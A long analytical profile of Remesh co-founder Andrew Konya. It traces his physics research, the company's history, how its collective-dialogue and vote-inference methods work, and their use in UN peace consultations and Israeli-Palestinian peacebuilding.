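# Andrew Konya's career from physics to Remesh and AI alignment

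## Physics training and the idea of a group speaking with one voice

Andrew Konya co-founded Remesh, an American company whose software lets one moderator hold a written conversation with hundreds of people at once. He earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Kent State University in Ohio in 2010, stayed there for doctoral study, and began work on what became Remesh in late 2012. He was chief executive until his co-founder Gary Ellis succeeded him and he moved to the new post of chief science officer. Remesh announced the change, and Mesh's profile page *Andrew Konya* dates it to April 2023. Remesh's *Our people* page now lists him as chief scientist.

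Remesh runs collective dialogues, which are moderated online exchanges where many people answer open questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. Konya's later research applies these dialogues to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as the people they affect want or intend. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues argue for combining the two.

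### Sheets that fold themselves

Konya did his doctoral research in chemical physics at Kent State's Liquid Crystal Institute, where his advisor was Robin Selinger, a physicist who simulates soft materials. Much of it concerned liquid crystal elastomers, which are rubbers with rod-shaped molecules in their polymer chains or hanging from them. The rods tend to point the same way. Heat disturbs that order, and because the rods pull on the chains around them, the rubber shrinks along the direction they pointed and swells across it. A manufacturer can fix a different direction at each point of a flat sheet while the rubber sets, so that the sheet bends and folds by itself when warmed. Physicists call this auto-origami. In a March 2013 conference talk, *Auto-origami with liquid crystal elastomers*, Konya and Selinger described building a catalogue of simple patterns and combining them to reach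 a chosen shape.

Three years later, Konya, Gimenez-Pinto and Selinger (2016) gave a fuller account in *Modeling Defects, Shape Evolution, and Programmed Auto-Origami in Liquid Crystal Elastomers*. Their simulations included the energy needed to bend such sheets, which pencil-and-paper predictions often leave out. In one case the rods run in circles around the centre of a square sheet. Theory predicts a cone on heating and a saddle on cooling, and the simulation produced both, but the heated sheet stayed flat until the molecular order had fallen by more than 0.2, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. Sheets with more complicated patterns had several regions that could pop up or down with equal probability, so heating them evenly left them in a disordered shape, while heating one side first gave an orderly one. They also designed a hinge with gaps in it, which bends without buckling,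 and a flat film that forms a raised heart.

They used finite element simulation. The program divides the sheet into small tetrahedra and adds up the total energy. Each tetrahedron contributes the elastic energy of its deformation and a term that links this deformation to the change in molecular order since the rubber set. The moving corners contribute kinetic energy. The force on a corner is the negative of the rate at which the potential energy changes with that corner's position. The program uses these forces to calculate where every corner will be a short time later, then recalculates the forces. Each tetrahedron acts only on its own four corners, so a graphics processor can work on many of them in parallel. Konya wrote the version for graphics processors, which made the simulations much faster. He also ran several of the design simulations and improved how the program displayed its results.

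In 2017 he co-authored an article in *Nature* about a polymer film that ripples under ultraviolet light. Kent State University's *Kent State Physicist Shines a Light On Complex* gives Selinger's explanation: the film flexes where the light strikes it, the flexed part shades the part behind, and this interplay of motion and shadow keeps the wave going. Selinger, Konya and fellow student Michael Varga built the model that explained the effect. Varga later worked at Remesh as a data engineer.

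The Org's *Andrew Konya*, another profile page, lists two research internships. At Goodyear, the tyre maker, he used a random-sampling method to predict how charged particles around a polymer affect its folding. At the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, he wrote particle-tracking software for a study of how the shape of grains affects their flow. Mesh lists the same internships. Neither profile gives dates, and the two are probably one source, since such pages usually copy what a person has published about himself. The Org also mentions a job at a semiconductor firm, where Konya developed neural networks for biological sensors.

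No documentary evidence shows that Konya received a doctorate. Around 2015 he told AlleyWatch's *This NYC Startup Will Help You Become a More Informed and Better* that he had put the PhD "on pause" to work on Remesh. Kent State University's *Andrew Konya, BS ’10, PhD candidate* (2016) calls him a candidate in its title, and the podcast notes in Data Gurus' *Andrew Konya* describe him in March 2018 as still working on the degree. A month later, a Kent State University article called him one of Selinger's graduate students, while identifying two of her other co-authors as PhD graduates. The Org lists only his bachelor's degree. He most likely left without finishing the PhD.

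### How Remesh began

In November 2012, during a week of fighting between Israel and Hamas, Konya was talking by video with friends on both sides. According to Remesh's founding story (Remesh, 2021), the friends thought neither government's actions represented its people, and one of them jokingly challenged Konya to build software that could. In an interview, Deltapath's *The Future of Communication Technology*, Konya says that the two friends, whom he knew from graduate school, argued through the history of the conflict and eventually agreed that neither wanted harm to come to the other. One then asked why Konya could not build an AI to represent a whole country's population, so that the two countries' AIs could talk it out in the same way.

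He worked on the algorithms part-time and built a prototype in 2013 at HacKSU, a student programming contest at Kent State. The university's office for student start-ups, Blackstone LaunchPad, advised him. In November 2013 the project won a $25,000 grant from the Innovation Fund, which supports young technology businesses in Northeast Ohio. Kent State University's *Kent State Blackstone LaunchPad Start-up Selected for Innovation Fund Grant* quotes Konya as saying that the team would not be satisfied "until nations of people can finally speak for themselves". In June 2014 Flashstarts, a Cleveland accelerator that gives new companies money and advice over a summer, accepted Remesh into a class of 12. A place in the class came with another $25,000 and help from up to 20 interns, according to Kent State University's *Blackstone LaunchPad Client Selected for 2014 Flashstarts Tech Accelerator Class*.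 By April 2015 Remesh was a free phone app, as Kent State University's *Kent State Student and Alumnus Launch Tech Startup Named Remesh* (2015) reported. Soon afterwards Remesh turned to market research, which made it a business.

Remesh is best dated to 2013 as a project and 2014 as a company. The algorithms, the prototype and the grant all came before 2014. The Mesh profile lists Konya as chief executive from February 2013 but puts the founding in 2014, as do his biography in the Deltapath interview and Sweeney's *Condensing the Conversation*, an article for Case Western Reserve University. FreshWater Cleveland, a local news site, reported in 2015 that Konya and Aaron Slodov formed the company when they joined Flashstarts.

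Remesh counts Slodov as its second full-time co-founder and Ellis as its third. Slodov, a former Google engineer who met Konya when both were undergraduates at Kent State, was already named as a co-founder in the grant announcement of December 2013. Ellis, a former political operative, joined in 2015. Later material often leaves Slodov out, which causes confusion. For example, a photograph caption in Kent State University's *Alumnus Who Aimed to Solve Major Problem Raises $25 Million*, from 2020, names only Ellis and Konya as co-founders.

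In that article, Charles Stack, who ran Flashstarts and became an early investor, recalled meeting Konya at a student event in the spring of 2013. Stack said that Konya and his partners were then working on "a separate idea that was too simple", and he asked to hear from Konya if he came up with something bigger. Stack does not say whether they met at HacKSU or at LaunchPad's Innov8athon, which Konya also attended that spring. If they met at HacKSU, then Konya did not show Remesh there, although the Remesh technology took shape at HacKSU according to the announcement of December 2013. The announcement, written within the year, deserves more weight than Stack's memory seven years later, but both can be true if the simpler idea belonged to the Innov8athon.

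### One message a minute

The early product let a person chat with a group as if it were one individual. When the person sent a message, the group's members took part in what Konya called a flash poll, which lasted about a minute, and the app sent the result back as the group's reply. Slodov said in Case Western Reserve University's *CWRU student startup software company secures $1 million in angel investment* (2016) that the software could "pick out the one at the top", meaning the answer that in theory best represented everyone. On that account, the group's reply was one member's wording, chosen by the votes of the rest. FreshWater Cleveland described the app less exactly, as turning many comments into "one cohesive statement", which might suggest that it blended them.

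Konya has drawn some links between his approach to this work and physics. He says in the Deltapath interview that his specialty was emergent behaviour, or how large numbers of simply interacting particles produce complex results, and that he looked for something similar in a crowd's opinions. He compares predicting missing votes from a small sample with compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a whole signal from a few measurements. To explain how software reduces thousands of opinions to something a moderator can read, he cites the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists keep only about 0.004 per cent of the data. He adds that people are much harder to model than particles. A biography in The GovLab's *Demos for Democracy features remesh, a Platform for Group Communication* (2014) credits his experience of mathematical modelling and his passion for linguistics for his "mathematical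 framework for collective speech". He does not trace the product to the elastomer simulations in either place.

### The case for a single voice

Konya's founding argument appears in pieces across several interviews. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Two people in conflict can talk it out.
2. Two countries cannot, because a population has no means of speaking as one, and the government that speaks in its place may not represent it.
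3. This is one reason why the Israeli-Palestinian conflict is so hard to solve. Citizens, in Konya's words to Kent State University, "didn't have a well-established or clear voice at the negotiating table".
4. Software can find out what a population would say, fast enough for a live conversation.

He concludes that software can give citizens the voice they lack. According to the GovLab biography, the hope is that conversation between countries in conflict could become a viable alternative to war.

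The first step relies heavily on the video call between Konya's two friends, who already knew and liked each other and did not have to give up land or security to agree. The second assumes that ordinary people want peace more than their leaders do. The friends believed this in 2012, but surveys could show the opposite, and representing the public accurately would then bring its anger into the negotiations. Konya concedes something similar in the Deltapath interview, where he warns that Remesh can help a community act as a single unit even when its intentions are malicious. He is more cautious about the negotiations, calling the missing public voice only one of the reasons for the deadlock. Even so, negotiators can ignore a clear message as easily as a muddled one. The United Nations later partly addressed this problem by running such dialogues itself.

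The last step, sending only the winning reply, can hide a large minority. Suppose 100 citizens must answer the question "Do you accept these ceasefire terms?" Fifty-five vote for "We accept" and 45 for "We refuse". The software sends "We accept" to the other side, which cannot tell whether the vote was 55 to 45 or 95 to 5. If the same two camps hold through ten questions, none of the ten replies comes from the 45. This is unfair, and in a peace process it is also dangerous, because the people left out are the ones most likely to resist the deal.

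In Konya's defence, governments silence minorities in the same way for years at a time, whereas voting on every message gives the losing side another chance a minute later. A single voice may therefore improve on what citizens have now, but it does not fulfil the promise in the early publicity that it would represent the thinking of everyone in the group.

Results from Remesh's own platform show that a single percentage can hide differences in what people support and who supports it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a screen of answers from 273 Americans to a question about how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when experts disagree. Eleven of the answers have 55 per cent agreement overall. Under one, the AI would rely heavily on trusted sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and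 Prevention (CDC), and under another it would avoid the topic altogether. If only one answer could win, a tie-break would decide what "the group" had said. The support also comes from different people. Giving users all the available information and referring them to the CDC has the agreement of 46 per cent of the youngest participants and 63 per cent of the oldest, while setting out the arguments on each side of the debate has 55 per cent agreement in both age groups.

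Remesh recognised part of the problem in its founding story, which says that a large group will hold divergent opinions and that users must be able to see results for separate subgroups. It has since changed how it picks answers. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the platform now selects statements for their ability to bridge groups that the organisers define in advance. One such measure is bridging agreement, the lowest level of agreement that an answer receives in any of the demographic groups compared. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used it with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). If the two camps in the ceasefire example are also the groups compared, "We accept" and "We refuse" both score zero, so a third statement has to win. The majority's answer is no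 longer presented as the whole group's, but a reader who sees only the winning statement will not learn that the group is split over the ceasefire.

Konya no longer treats the choice of aggregation rule as a solved problem. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* acknowledges that the will of many people is not uniform and that turning it into a single decision requires some method of aggregation. He and his co-authors take no firm position on which method is right.

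## Remesh as a company and how its dialogues work

By the summer of 2015 Remesh had five employees and a free phone app, and its founders needed something to sell. That June the company was accepted into the Barclays Accelerator, a 12-week programme in New York. Techstars, an American firm that trains start-ups, ran the programme for Barclays, a British bank, and each place came with $120,000. Half the team spent the summer in New York while the rest stayed in Cleveland, FreshWater Cleveland reported in August.

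Konya told AlleyWatch that the founders had identified over a hundred uses that could earn money, many of them in financial technology, and wanted the accelerator's help choosing among them. They planned to start with customer and employee research, a market he valued at about $30 billion, and to sell the software by subscription. Kate Harmon, who advised Konya at Kent State, told the university that he had "no interest in business whatsoever" at the time and took it up to bring his idea to more people.

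At the accelerator's closing presentation, Konya showed a new web-based platform. ParticipateDB's *Remesh 2015 Demo Day Pitch* (2015) dates the recording to 16 October 2015. Kent State University later mistakenly placed the accelerator in the summer of 2016. The recording, press reports from the time and Remesh's own history all indicate 2015.

Selling to researchers changed what the software had to produce. People chatting with a crowd on the phone app needed only a one-sentence reply, but a company testing an advertisement wants to know which customers disliked it and why. GreenBook's *Remesh, a IIeX Competition Winner, Is Poised To Disrupt Qual Research* (2016) described software that sorted answers during the conversation, so that a moderator could put follow-up questions to thousands of people as if to a small group. The profile's praise is weak evidence of quality, because GreenBook,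 a trade publisher, ran it as one of the perks of a $20,000 prize that Remesh had just won. The software kept the single reply for a while alongside the new tools. FinSMEs (2017) still described software that reduced hundreds of answers to "one single representative answer" and then charted the rest.

In 2016 Remesh raised $1 million from backers including Charles Stack and Steve Schlesinger, the head of a market research firm, according to MrWeb. LionBird Ventures led a $2.25 million seed round in April 2017, bringing the total to $3.85 million, according to FinSMEs. Sweeney reported that the company then had paying customers and eight employees. General Catalyst, a larger venture capital firm, led a $10 million round in March 2018. SiliconANGLE's *AI-based corporate research software firm Remesh raises $10M* (2018) put the total at $13.8 million. General Catalyst also led a $25 million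 round in March 2020, when Remesh (2020) said that it had raised over $38 million in total and had grown 2.5-fold a year for three years.

### "Representative intelligence"

In Remesh's press release for the 2018 round, Konya said the company was trying to solve "representative intelligence", which he defined as intelligence "capable of engaging, understanding and authentically representing scalable groups of people". He called it one of the most important problems of the next decade. Such a system has to converse with a group of any size, work out what its members think, and represent them accurately enough that an outsider can rely on the result.

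This is close to what his friend had asked for in 2012, an AI that could speak for a country. It was also a sales message, and Konya's author biography at SmartBrief presents representative intelligence as the modern replacement for traditional market research. Most of Remesh's customers used the platform to get feedback on products and advertisements, consult employees and collect ideas, none of which requires software to negotiate on anyone's behalf.

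### The change of chief executive

In September 2020, Konya was still chief executive, and Ellis was president and chief operating officer. Ellis, who had run the revenue and operations teams, later succeeded him as chief executive. Remesh linked the change to its first features built on large language models, which would summarise long sets of written answers. By then, Remesh counted more than 1,000 companies as users, including Barclays and Nestlé.

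Remesh's announcement is undated. The usual date of April 2023 comes from Mesh, a contacts service that builds its profiles automatically. The year is probably right, since many software companies were adding their first language-model features then, but no first-hand source confirms the month. Remesh's current team page still lists Ellis as chief executive.

### One round of a dialogue

During a collective dialogue, the moderator can send participants something to read, a poll with fixed options or an open question. An open question starts a collective response process, which is one round of the dialogue. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023), which Konya and three co-authors wrote in 2019, gives figures for a real round. Its participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

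Together with the fuller description that Konya and colleagues gave in their 2023 paper on policy development, the example runs as follows.

1. The moderator asks, "What could Amazon do to improve your experience on Mechanical Turk?"
2. Participants answer in their own words. They can send more than one answer, and in this round 101 people wrote 147.
3. The software shows each participant some of the other answers, one at a time, and asks whether he or she agrees. The workers cast 1,283 of these agreement votes, or about 13 each.
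4. The software also shows answers in pairs and asks which one the participant prefers. The workers made 1,232 of these choices, or about 12 each.
5. The software estimates how each participant would have voted on the answers that he or she did not see.
6. The moderator receives the results. On the current platform these include the common topics, the share of people who agree with each answer, the same share within each demographic group, and a varied selection of answers. The selection contains at least one answer that each participant prefers to most others.

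A live round takes a few minutes, after which participants see a sample of representative answers and the share of the group that agreed with their own. The moderator can then continue with the planned questions or ask about something unexpected. *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) treats this feedback as the defining feature of a collective dialogue. For example, a city might ask residents to name the most important challenge in education, then ask them how to solve it. A dialogue usually has about ten open questions and lasts 15 to 60 minutes, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*.

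Participants can also take part at different times, which is easier to organise. In this format, they vote only on earlier participants' answers and do not see the group's results. The moderator can still change a question, but only later participants will receive the new version. Almost nobody is left to vote on the last answers.

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) places these systems between surveys and focus groups. Suppose the workers' main complaint is one Amazon has never thought of. A multiple-choice survey could reach thousands of them and miss it, because it measures support only for the options its designers wrote. A focus group of eight might bring it out, and the moderator could ask what people meant. But such a small group cannot show how many others share the complaint, and one confident speaker may sway the rest. In a collective dialogue, one worker can type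 the complaint, others can vote on it, and the moderator can ask about it minutes later. Everyone writes at once, so nobody can dominate the discussion.

Unlike in a focus group, however, participants cannot talk to each other directly. They can vote on a stranger's answer but cannot ask its writer to explain it. As with a survey, the results describe a wider population only if the participants resemble it.

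### Estimating the missing votes

Participants don't have time to vote on every answer, so elicitation inference estimates the votes they don't cast. In the 2019 test, Bilich and colleagues collected an average of 136 answers and 1,537 agreement votes per question from 111 participants. That is about a tenth of the roughly 15,100 possible votes (111 × 136).

The method uses a table with a row for each participant and a column for each answer. The entry mᵢⱼ measures how much person *i* favours answer *j*. The program cannot observe these numbers, so it looks for values that make the recorded votes likely, using two rules:

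Probability that person *i* agrees with answer *j* = σ(mᵢⱼ + bᵢ)

Probability that person *i* prefers answer *j* to answer *k* = σ(mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ)

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term bᵢ allows for people who tend to agree with everything, or with nothing. The example here sets it to zero for simplicity, as does a poster on the same work by Bilich and colleagues. A person whose entries for two answers are 2 and −1 has an 88 per cent chance of agreeing with the first and a 27 per cent chance of agreeing with the second. If asked to choose between them, the person would prefer the first 95 per cent of the time.

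Many ways of filling in the missing votes fit the recorded votes equally well, so the program assumes that a few patterns explain most of the table. Among the Amazon workers, one pattern might separate people who care most about pay from people who care most about having their work unfairly rejected. Each person and each answer has a position on that scale, and multiplying the two positions gives the pattern's contribution to the table entry for that person and answer. If a worker has agreed with three answers about pay, the program will predict that she agrees with a fourth that she never saw.

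Any table is a sum of such patterns, each with a weight called a singular value. Bilich and colleagues limit the total of these weights, known as the nuclear norm. A table built from many strong patterns would exceed the limit, so the program tends to produce tables built from a few. In an older method, known from Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, the programmer has to fix the maximum number of patterns in advance. Limiting the total weight avoids that choice, though someone still has to decide what the limit should be.

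Once the table is complete, the predicted share of the *N* participants who agree with answer *j* is the average of their individual probabilities:

Shareⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ σ(mᵢⱼ)

For three people with entries of 2, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 88, 50 and 27 per cent, and the predicted share is 55 per cent.

As a side effect, the limit tends to pull entries towards zero, which corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of agreement. An answer with very few votes may therefore look evenly divided only because the program has little data on it. Remesh has since changed its methods, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes a newer version that adds language models to the underlying patterns.

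### The test on online workers

To test the model, Bilich and colleagues hid some of the recorded votes, trained it on the rest and checked its predictions against the hidden votes. They split the data 50 times, using between 5 and 95 per cent of it for training. Accuracy levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent once the model had about 15 votes from each participant, counting both agreement votes and pair choices. An equal mix of the two kinds worked best, though the researchers described the effect as relatively small.

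The sources differ slightly on the size of the test. The poster gives 111 participants and the paper's main text gives 110, while its appendix lists between 95 and 111 depending on the question. The main text mentions five questions, but the appendix lists four, and the published averages match those four. Whichever counts are used, the participants cast about a tenth of the possible votes.

Whether 70 to 80 per cent accuracy is good depends on how often people agreed. If three-quarters of the hidden votes were "agree", a program that always guessed "agree" would be right 75 per cent of the time. Bilich and colleagues compare their model's margin of error with that of simple vote counting, but they report no such comparison for accuracy. But a moderator mostly wants to know what share of the group agrees, and some of the errors about individuals cancel out in an average.

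The margin of error was the harder problem, because a moderator needs it within seconds. The program estimates it by generating many tables that are consistent with the votes and measuring how much the predicted share varies between them. With 15 votes per person, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a thorough way of generating such tables, took about 23 minutes, while stochastic weight averaging took about 10 seconds. The faster method starts from a table that fits the votes well, keeps adjusting it in large steps and uses the tables it produces along the way as the sample. The margins from the two methods differed by about 0.2 percentage points on average. But with fewer than two votes per person, the faster method's margins were far too narrow.

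At 15 votes per person, the model gave a margin of 1.5 percentage points either way (one standard deviation), much narrower than counting votes alone would give. If half of those 15 were agreement votes, each answer would have received only about six of them, and counting six votes from an evenly divided group leaves a margin of about 20 points. The extra precision comes from the pair choices and from the assumption that a few patterns explain the table. If that assumption is wrong, the real error could be much larger than 1.5 points. The match between the fast and slow methods would not reveal this, because both use the same model.

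The researchers could have checked the predicted shares directly by asking every participant to vote on every answer to one question, about 136 votes each, and comparing the true shares with the predicted ones. They reported neither such a check nor the accuracy of the shares within demographic groups, where errors cancel out less because there are fewer people.

The test also took place in what Bilich and colleagues call a low-risk environment. Besides the question about Amazon, they asked about free time, motivation in life and the most important political issue in five years. The workers had little reason to hide their views, and no organised group had much reason to distort the results. In a war, people may fear the authorities, and an armed group may send its supporters to take part. Opinions may also be divided between two hostile camps. This could make votes easier to predict, since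 many would depend on a person's camp, but the program could also mistake a small group with its own views for part of one camp.

Bilich and colleagues planned a pilot in a mediation process before any use in an active conflict, and they name three risks.

- **Unrepresentative data.** Questions may be biased, participants may not pay attention, and the sample may be poor or include malicious actors. The authors want trained moderators, proper sampling, checks on who is taking part and random human checks of the data.
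- **A faulty model.** The model may predict badly or the code may contain errors. The authors want someone to verify the model's performance when it goes into real use.
- **Misread results.** A moderator may lack the context to understand an answer, or the stated confidence may be wrong. The authors want moderators to take that context into account and every machine-learning result to include an estimate of confidence.

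All three concern the accuracy of the results. The list leaves out the danger to participants, who could face reprisals if an armed group learned what they had written.

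## Work with the United Nations and peacebuilders

UN mediators first used Remesh in June 2020 in Yemen, which was at war. Daanish Masood, who worked in the Innovation Cell of the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), led the project. The year before, he had written *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* with Konya and two others.

UN mediators use "inclusivity" to mean how far a peace process and its outcome reflect the views and needs of the conflict parties and other people affected. Talks between a government and a rebel army can represent both sides perfectly and still not be very inclusive if they leave out displaced families, women's groups and smaller parties. Adding delegations takes time, and each one makes agreement harder.

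Konya and his co-authors thought software could ease this trade-off. Altiok's *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, presented in 2023, summarises their claim that mediators could reach agreements sooner without giving up inclusivity. In *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, an article from the UN envoy's office (OSESGY), Masood made the narrower claim that mediators had lacked a systematic way to talk with the public and poll it at scale, in real time and at fairly low cost.

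### Yemen and Libya

The Yemeni dialogue took three hours over two days and had more than 500 participants. OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020) does not name the software, but Wählisch and Kufus, both former UN practitioners, identify it as Remesh in *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (2025).

More than a dozen Yemeni and international organisations recruited the participants from political parties, women's networks, youth groups, the media and civil society. About 57 per cent lived in Yemen, mostly in three cities, and 30 to 35 per cent were women. The envoy's team asked about a nationwide ceasefire, the political process, and humanitarian and economic measures. Ninety-five per cent agreed that an effective response to Covid-19 required a ceasefire, and 85 per cent called resuming peace talks important and urgent.

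Paying civil servants' salaries had the most support, with 99 per cent calling it important and urgent. Few people would object to it, so a mediator learns little from a figure that high. The ranking was more useful, because 76 per cent put salaries above every other humanitarian or economic measure.

Martin Griffiths, then the envoy, said that consultations like this would inform his proposals and mediation strategy. He acknowledged that the consultations had limits "in terms of reach and representation", and did not say which proposals would change. Muna Luqman, who founded the aid group Food4Humanity and took part, told OSESGY that people were still waiting for their salaries.

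Luqman liked the anonymity and thought the participants were representative. But she missed most of the open questions because the next question appeared before she could send her answer. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, had to refresh the page repeatedly on a slow connection. If only fast typists with good connections can answer the open questions, everyone else ends up voting on those people's ideas.

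The UN mission in Libya held five dialogues. It recruited participants through an open public call and also held sessions for young people, according to Wählisch and Kufus. The best documented dialogue took place in January 2021, when Stephanie Williams, the mission's acting head, questioned 1,000 Libyans about politics, security and the economy. She had just come from a committee meeting of the Libyan Political Dialogue Forum, UN-backed talks on setting up a transitional government. IRCAI's *AI for Peacebuilding* (2021), an award entry from DPPA, confirms that the platform used was Remesh. Konya also co-wrote a 2021 conference paper on the Libyan dialogues with Masood, Wählisch and the pollster Colin Irwin.

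UNSMIL's own account, *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), reports that over 70 per cent of participants thought the committee had made good progress, 69 per cent wanted a unified interim government, and 76 per cent favoured national elections on 24 December 2021. Every participant supported the October 2020 ceasefire. Unanimity among 1,000 people just after a civil war probably means that the ceasefire's opponents stayed away.

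Wählisch and Kufus write that Williams took the findings back to the negotiating parties and included them in briefings to the UN Security Council. The mission also published the findings, partly to put pressure on the negotiators. Williams told Costa in an interview that she used the dialogues to rebut claims that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted elections (*Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, 2025). *Peace in the Digital Age* (2025), from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, credits the dialogues with helping to make politicians acknowledge public opinion.

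Enterprise, a news outlet summarising a *Washington Post* report, said that mediators presented Libyans' answers at the ceasefire talks as public opinion. The parties signed the ceasefire three months before the January dialogue, so that dialogue cannot have shaped it, though an earlier one might have.

Later events do not settle the matter either. In February 2021 the Forum chose a unity government, as most participants had wished, but it had been working towards one before Williams asked them. The authorities then postponed the December election indefinitely. The postponement neither proves nor refutes the method, because politicians can block an election that most people want even when a mediator has measured the demand well.

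### Iraq, Haiti and later use

The Iraqi dialogue was much smaller. About 85 people took an active part, according to UN Web TV's *Marwa's Election*. In September 2021, ahead of the parliamentary election that October, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, head of the UN mission in Iraq, asked voters about their hopes and concerns, changes in their communities and what they expected of the candidates. UN Web TV's *Making People's Voices Matter* names Remesh as the platform, though it dates the UN's partnership with the company to 2021, a year too late.

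UN Iraq (2021) mostly covers what she said. She urged people to vote, explained the new electoral system and stressed that Iraqis, not the UN, were running the election. The account gives no results or explanation of how the mission found its participants. On this evidence, the event was closer to voter education than to mediation.

Haiti is the least documented case. Konya and colleagues list it among the UN's Remesh dialogues and cite a project page they date to 2022. According to UN Web TV's short film *Carol's voice from Haiti*, the aim was to hear the public's views on the country's situation and the UN office's work there. Neither source states how many people took part, how the UN recruited them, what they said or what officials did with their responses.

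By Konya and colleagues' count, the UN had run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh by 2025. *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026), from the Finnish peace organisation CMI, says that the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs has adapted the platform in more than 20 contexts, including Afghanistan and Guatemala.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

In April 2024 Konya returned to the conflict that had prompted Remesh. He and his colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society peacebuilding organisations whose members had struggled to talk to each other since the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed. They held separate rounds for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, with about 100 participants in total, then a joint round for all three groups with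 about 120.

The group that went first had to do so without reassurance from the others. Because of the imbalance of power, the organisers had Israeli Jews go first. Each round worked as follows.

1. Participants took part anonymously in a collective dialogue on Remesh.
2. The team selected answers with support across groups. It used bridging agreement and a method from Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, which estimates an answer's appeal after allowing for the side its voters are on. The second method rescued answers that a single small subgroup would otherwise have blocked, perhaps because the software had mispredicted its votes.
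3. A GPT-4 language model drew out the separate ideas and wrote each as a clear statement, keeping participants' wording where it could. Native speakers checked the statements, and representatives of each side approved them.
4. Every participant voted on every statement and ranked them. The software estimated no votes at this stage.

With the language model, drafting that can take months of negotiation took a few hours. The final vote showed whether people agreed with the result, so nobody had to trust the model or the inferred votes for that.

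In the separate rounds, each group named "red lines", meaning conduct that would make dialogue impossible. These included lines it would not cross itself and lines the other side must not cross. For example, Palestinians ruled out calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. For each of the top three demands on either side, Konya and colleagues found an arguably related commitment from the other.

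Some of the matches are loose. Palestinians objected to support for the war and to calling the Israeli army moral, but the nearest Israeli commitment was against harming Palestinian civilians, which an Israeli could hold to while still thinking the army moral. Discussion of another red line was more productive. Israeli Jews would not accept anyone justifying the 7 October attack, and some people feared that this would rule out discussing its causes. The facilitators and stakeholders agreed that people could explain why the attack happened without crossing the line, as long as they did not call it morally right.

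The joint round produced ten published statements. The table gives the bridging agreement of each across the three groups.

| Addressed to | Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| World leaders | Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| World leaders | International fund towards a comprehensive solution | 93% |
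| World leaders | Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| World leaders | Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Residents | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
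| Residents | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

The team also gave the three groups equal weight in the rankings, whatever their size. One measure, the Dowdall score, gives a statement 1 point for ranking first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The team averaged the points within each group and then across the groups, so a statement that everyone ranked first would score 1. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88, and no other demand to world leaders exceeded 0.33. The order below first place depended on the counting rule. Recognising both sides' trauma had the lowest Dowdall score of the five but came second in an instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first places.

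ALLMEP now had a joint letter with five demands to use in its advocacy. Reaching this point during a war was an achievement, and many people involved had doubted that a constructive joint dialogue was possible. But the participants were self-selected peacebuilders who, like the two friends on Konya's video call in 2012, were already willing to talk. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general.

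The statements also leave the hardest questions unresolved. Self-determination for both peoples won the most support, but the statement doesn't specify where the border would run or who would govern Jerusalem. The statement on occupation and settlements, which would require something specific of one side, won the least. Konya and colleagues concede that bland or abstract statements tend to score better on measures of agreement, and they want future software to score how concrete a statement is.

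Translation was another weak point. Participants in the joint round wrote in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on live machine translations that no human had checked. The team also published only selected results, with no separate figures for each side, because it feared that someone could use the rest to sow division. This is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't see where the process failed to find common ground.

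### Who can answer, and who is safe

Altiok, a doctoral student in peace studies, interviewed participants in the UN's Libyan and Yemeni dialogues. In preliminary findings, Altiok reports that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, created new privacy concerns and broke the principle of doing no harm.

DPPA's figures support the first point. Women made up no more than 15 per cent of any Libyan dialogue, according to IRCAI. If they were 15 per cent of the January group, the 76 per cent who supported elections could have included every woman and 72 per cent of everyone else, or no women and 89 per cent of everyone else. DPPA's team had to analyse women's answers separately to find out what they thought.

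Practitioners reply that they can widen access. Wählisch and Kufus write that the UN studied internet use in each country before a dialogue, and that they chose Remesh partly because it is text-based and needs little bandwidth. In Guatemala, DPPA paid for mobile data for about 200 participants in each of three youth dialogues. UN DPPA's *Using the Power of AI to Boost Youth Political Participation in Guatemala* reports that about 60 per cent of the participants were women and 40 per cent identified as Indigenous.

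These measures help only people who have a phone. Face-to-face surveys can reach people without one, even in dangerous places. Chatham House's *What Haitians want from the next phase of UN and international support* (2026), for example, surveyed 1,332 adults across Haiti in person. Konya and colleagues suggest having a varied group write the statements online and a representative sample vote on them by telephone or in person.

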